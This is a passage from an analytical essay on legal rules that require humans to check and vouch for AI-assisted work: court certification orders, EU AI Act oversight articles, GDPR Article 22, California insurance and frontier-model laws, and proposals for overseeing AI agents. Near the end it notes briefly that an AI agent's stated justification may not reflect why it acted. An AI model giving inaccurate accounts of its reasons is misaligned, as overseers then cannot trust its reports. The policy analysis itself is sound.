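3. *Does it state the check?* Someone who signs only for "review" can assume that a colleague checked the calculations.
4. *Does the person have the skill, the time and the power to refuse?* A junior lawyer with twenty minutes for a forty-page brief may have only the first.
5. *Does anyone record the check?* The clinicians in the knee study sincerely denied that the AI had misled them, so memory is a poor substitute.
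6. *Does a false approval have consequences?* Otherwise a signer who never checks saves time at no risk.

If a rule fails most of the six tests, the reader gets little more than a name. A rule that passes all six could still let errors through, because even careful reviewers miss many.

### Court orders on AI use

Judges began writing rules within days of the news about Steven Schwartz's invented cases. On May 30, 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, started requiring a certificate from every lawyer in his cases. The lawyer had to promise either that no part of any filing would come from generative AI, or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. In June, Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade told lawyers to identify the AI program they had used and the passages it had drafted, and to certify that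 using it had not exposed confidential information.

Starr described the check more precisely than Rule 11 does. But lawyers filed his certificate when they first appeared in a case, before they had written most of their papers, so they were promising to check future briefs, not confirming that they had checked a particular one. Vaden's notice came with the filing and showed the judge which passages to look at, but not whether anyone had checked them.

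Later that year, the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers who used generative AI in appeals to certify that all the resulting text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human", according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). That human could have been anyone, including an assistant with no legal training. The court could have struck the filing and sanctioned the lawyer for a material misrepresentation, as Law360's *5th Circ. Eyes Barring AI Use, Mandating Accuracy Check* reported.

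More than a dozen lawyers and a Texas federal judge objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposed AI rule. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) adds that some feared it would discourage useful work with AI. The court abandoned the proposal in June 2024. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

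Critics of these certificates make the same point about Rule 11, which already requires a reasonable inquiry whatever tool the lawyer used. They are right about penalties, since judges have sanctioned many lawyers without any special certificate. Disclosing the use of a tool also doesn't show whether the lawyer checked its output, and someone who signs briefs unread will probably sign the certificate unread too. But a certificate like Starr's could teach lawyers about the risk as well as hold them responsible. Schwartz did not know that ChatGPT could invent a case, and a form telling him to look up each one in a legal database might have prevented his mistake. That benefit has shrunk as warnings about invented cases have spread.

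Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson of Oklahoma, who had penalised the lawyers in *Mattox*, requires signers to check their citations but not to disclose AI use. His chambers' *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026) says that a reasonable inquiry "requires human verification of cited authority", and warns that disclosing AI use will not excuse an error. It also tells signers they are certifying that their authorities exist and are accurately represented, though the text of Rule 11 does not say this.

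These guidelines are the most useful of the court rules because they tell an honest lawyer what to do, but they don't say whether the signer must do the verifying personally. One heading calls responsibility for accuracy "absolute", which sounds like a guarantee that the work is correct, although the text describes a duty of inquiry. A lawyer who looked up a case in a database that contained a mistake would have met that duty but broken the guarantee.

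All these courts could assume that part of the fourth test was met, because a lawyer has a licence and can refuse to sign. None of them mentioned time, and none required lawyers to keep a record of what they had checked.

### High-risk systems in Europe

The best-known oversight rule is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, though the knee clinicians knew about the AI's errors and still followed many of them.

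The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement meets most of the fourth test, although an employer could argue that support does not include time.

Neither article generally requires the overseer to examine each result. A company could assign someone to watch a dashboard of hiring decisions and step in when a number looks odd. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in those settings can lead to wrongful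 detention.

The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These might show that an employee clicked "approve" at 10:42, but not whether the employee had read the application.

A company that fails to provide oversight can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*. These articles don't require the overseer to sign anything, and the people affected don't have to be told who the overseer was.

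Companies do not yet have to comply. An amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. More detail may arrive before those dates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention further guidance to come on how to comply, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight, was open for public comment until October 7.

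A company cannot avoid these duties by adding a person to the process. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) describes the Commission's view that a system's risk class is the same whether or not a person takes part. This removes one reason to employ people who only appear to make decisions.

Regulators may still reward the appearance of oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that Article 14 demands an ability regulators cannot observe. They can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would notice a mistake. The ability also fades when the system works well, because the overseer seldom has to use it. A company could test its overseers with planted errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, but neither article requires this.

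### Text that a human has reviewed

Another part of the AI Act lets human review replace disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI to write text published to inform the public about matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI wrote it. Article 50(4) lifts that duty if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

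The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) set a demanding standard for the exemption. People with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. An editor who relies on the exemption needs real authority to approve, alter or reject the text. It isn't enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, pass the text through another AI system, or give "cursory editorial approval".

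Under the guidelines, an article also loses the exemption if an AI system substantively rewrites it after the editor has signed off. A publisher therefore cannot use a signature on one version to vouch for another.

The publisher must make public the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, but this can be a company or a job title. Readers may therefore learn who is legally responsible but not who checked the facts. Publishers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Under the code, publishers without existing editorial procedures must describe how they organise review but need not document each review.

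That omission matters because reviewed work doesn't need a label. A reader of an unlabelled article cannot tell whether a journalist wrote it, an editor checked an AI draft, or the publisher skipped the check. An investigator could ask the editor, but would struggle to disprove the answer without a record.

### When a score decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

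The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered a version of this problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what lay behind its assessment, it told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

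If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have had no right to an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it (Boardman and Lölfing, *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*). The ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

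Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that human involvement makes no difference if people nearly always follow the score. That is a fair reading of the result, but the judges did not examine how bank employees worked or say how often an employee must disagree. Frequent agreement may also just mean that the scores are usually right.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. A company in that position may have to prove that its reviewers really made the decision, so it has good reason to keep records.

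The European Commission later proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a general prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change.

### Doctors and insurance denials

California has a more specific rule for health insurers. *SB 1120*, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

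California law already required insurers to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, along with the clinical reasons. The doctor can therefore call that person and ask what they read. A regulator can fine an insurer that breaks these rules, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

SB 1120 is the strongest of the current rules on the first three tests, because it requires a named professional to consider specified information about one patient. Cigna's doctors could not have complied by signing off on a list of claims without opening the files. However, many states already required a doctor to review such claims when Cigna's doctors were averaging 1.2 seconds on each, and SB 1120 sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. An insurer could display the patient's history on the same screen as the "deny" button and say that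 its doctors had considered it.

The text of a 2025 Arizona law addresses this weakness by requiring the insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To enforce this, an inspector would need evidence of what the director looked at, such as which files they opened and for how long.

### Who vouches for a frontier model?

Frontier AI laws cover the companies that build the most capable models. California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, a standard similar to Rule 11's. The company can face a penalty of up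 to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require any officer to sign the framework or the report. If a developer says its model passed a safety test, the public knows which company made the claim but not which person takes responsibility for it.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will go further with the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can find faults that an executive would prefer not to see. But the main duties in both states fall on the company, and an annual audit cannot replace an officer who knows on the day of release whether the tests took place.

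An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. No such officer could check every experiment, but they could sign the kind of certificate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of a chief executive, which covers both the report and the procedures behind it. An officer who had to sign that would have a reason to question the testing team before the release.

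### How the rules compare

| Rule | Named person | Must examine the work | States the check | Skill, time and power to refuse | Record of the check | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's 2023 order | Yes, the lawyer | Some human must | Yes | Partly, through the licence | No | Yes, for the lawyer |
| Fifth Circuit proposal | Yes, the filer | Some human must | Partly | Partly, through the licence | No | Yes, for the filer |
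| Robertson's guidelines | Yes, the signer | Some human must check authorities | Partly | Partly, through the licence | No | Yes, for the signer |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Assigned, but not disclosed | Only for biometric matches | No | All but time | System logs only | For the company |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) exemption | Person, company or job title | Yes | Yes, facts at least | All but time | No | For the publisher |
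| GDPR, Article 22 | No | In effect, to avoid the rule | No | Partly, through court rulings | Only if the company must prove it | For the company |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, to the treating doctor | Yes | Yes | Skill, but not time | Reasons for the denial | For the insurer |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Published framework and reports | For the company |

No rule in the table limits how much one person may approve in a day. Legislators could add a limit fairly easily, since an organisation can count approvals without judging their quality. The large number of affidavits Stephan signed exposed him, and a regulator who received monthly counts could have found him without a lawsuit.

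The court rules also mostly penalise the person who signed, while the other rules penalise the organisation. Penalising only the organisation makes sense when the organisation sets the pace of work, but does less to deter an individual who could have checked and chose not to.

### Can an oversight rule make a bad system more acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and argued that such policies can do harm. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others demanded meaningful human involvement. Green objected that research gave little reason to think people could do what these policies expected of them.

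In his view, the policies then give false reassurance. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can keep it by promising that an official will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official instead of on the people who chose the algorithm, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

His criticism applies most clearly to rules that relax a safeguard when a human takes part. A company can avoid Article 22 by adding a genuine decision-maker, and a publisher can drop the AI label after a genuine review. Both have a reason to use the cheapest person whose involvement might pass as genuine. The criticism applies less to the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the other duties remain whether or not a person is involved.

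The argument is also weaker where people can do the check well. Almost anyone, for example, can look up whether a court case exists. Even a reviewer who catches few errors may help a person with unusual circumstances, such as a loan applicant whose missed payments were the bank's mistake. That applicant needs someone who will listen and has the power to change the result.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both arguments for public review and approval. He did not propose removing people, but an agency would have to test its officials on realistic cases before the public review. If they missed most of the errors, the agency could not cite their approval as a safeguard. The tests would also reveal cases where the system is so accurate that officials add more errors than they remove.

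### Giving overseers real authority

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what overseers need to monitor a system and to intervene in it. To monitor, they need the right information, and they must notice signs of trouble in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and an action that is available in time. A radiologist who spots a wrong diagnosis but cannot edit the report is able to monitor but not intervene, which leaves the patient no better off.

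They also describe oversight at several levels. The radiologist corrects one report, a developer looks for patterns across thousands, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the system. This helps with errors that no single reviewer could see, such as a slightly higher miss rate for one group of patients.

Gaube and colleagues turned this framework into a template in which an organisation writes down each overseer's tasks, authority and limits. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, as the lawyers in *Lexos* did. Filling in the template revealed this risk before it could hurt an applicant. But an organisation can complete the template and still not follow it, and Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

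AI agents are harder to oversee because they take so many small actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If it handles 40 and she spends a minute approving each, she spends 40 minutes of every hour on approvals and might as well answer the messages herself.

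They propose that she exercise most of her control before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes rules for it, such as never mentioning unpublished results and asking her before replying to a journalist. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and improves the rules. She must answer to anyone harmed, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

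That arrangement passes several of the six tests, since it identifies a responsible person, gives her power over the agent and leaves a record. But she doesn't examine most actions before they take effect, so the arrangement suits meeting invitations better than court filings or medical decisions. The logs also need to come from the software itself, because an agent's justification may not reflect why it acted.

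Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests that a company selling AI-assisted work show its oversight is real by promising to pay the client if the work fails. Suppose a failure would cost the client €100,000, but the client could prove it only half the time. The company would have to promise €200,000 for the client to recover the full loss on average. If the client checked the work with the same AI model that produced it, the model might miss its own errors, reducing the chance of proof to 30%, and the company would have to promise about €333,000.

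The promise works only if the company has enough money to pay and a court is willing to enforce a payment above the actual loss. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human expertise as a reason to enforce one. Like any guarantee, the promise also does little for people outside the contract, such as a job applicant whom the client's AI system wrongly rejects.

### What stronger rules would cost

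Cigna's doctors rejected 300,000 claims in two months at 1.2 seconds each, a total of 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 70 doctors over those two months. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the longer reviews would have cost $3.75 million, or $12.50 a claim.

Policyholders would probably pay some of that cost through higher premiums. But California requires a clinician only for decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can save the $12.50 by paying the claim. That may be the better outcome for a cheap test, while for a $50,000 operation, five minutes of a doctor's time adds very little to the cost.

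Hiring has no equally safe default. An employer with 5,000 applicants for one job cannot accept everyone it lacks the time to assess. If the law required ten minutes of human attention for each rejection, the employer would need more than 800 hours, and might advertise less widely or consider only people its staff already knew. A person could instead examine a random sample of the rejections, plus any that applicants ask to have reviewed, which would take less time. The employer should then tell the other applicants that nobody has read their applications.
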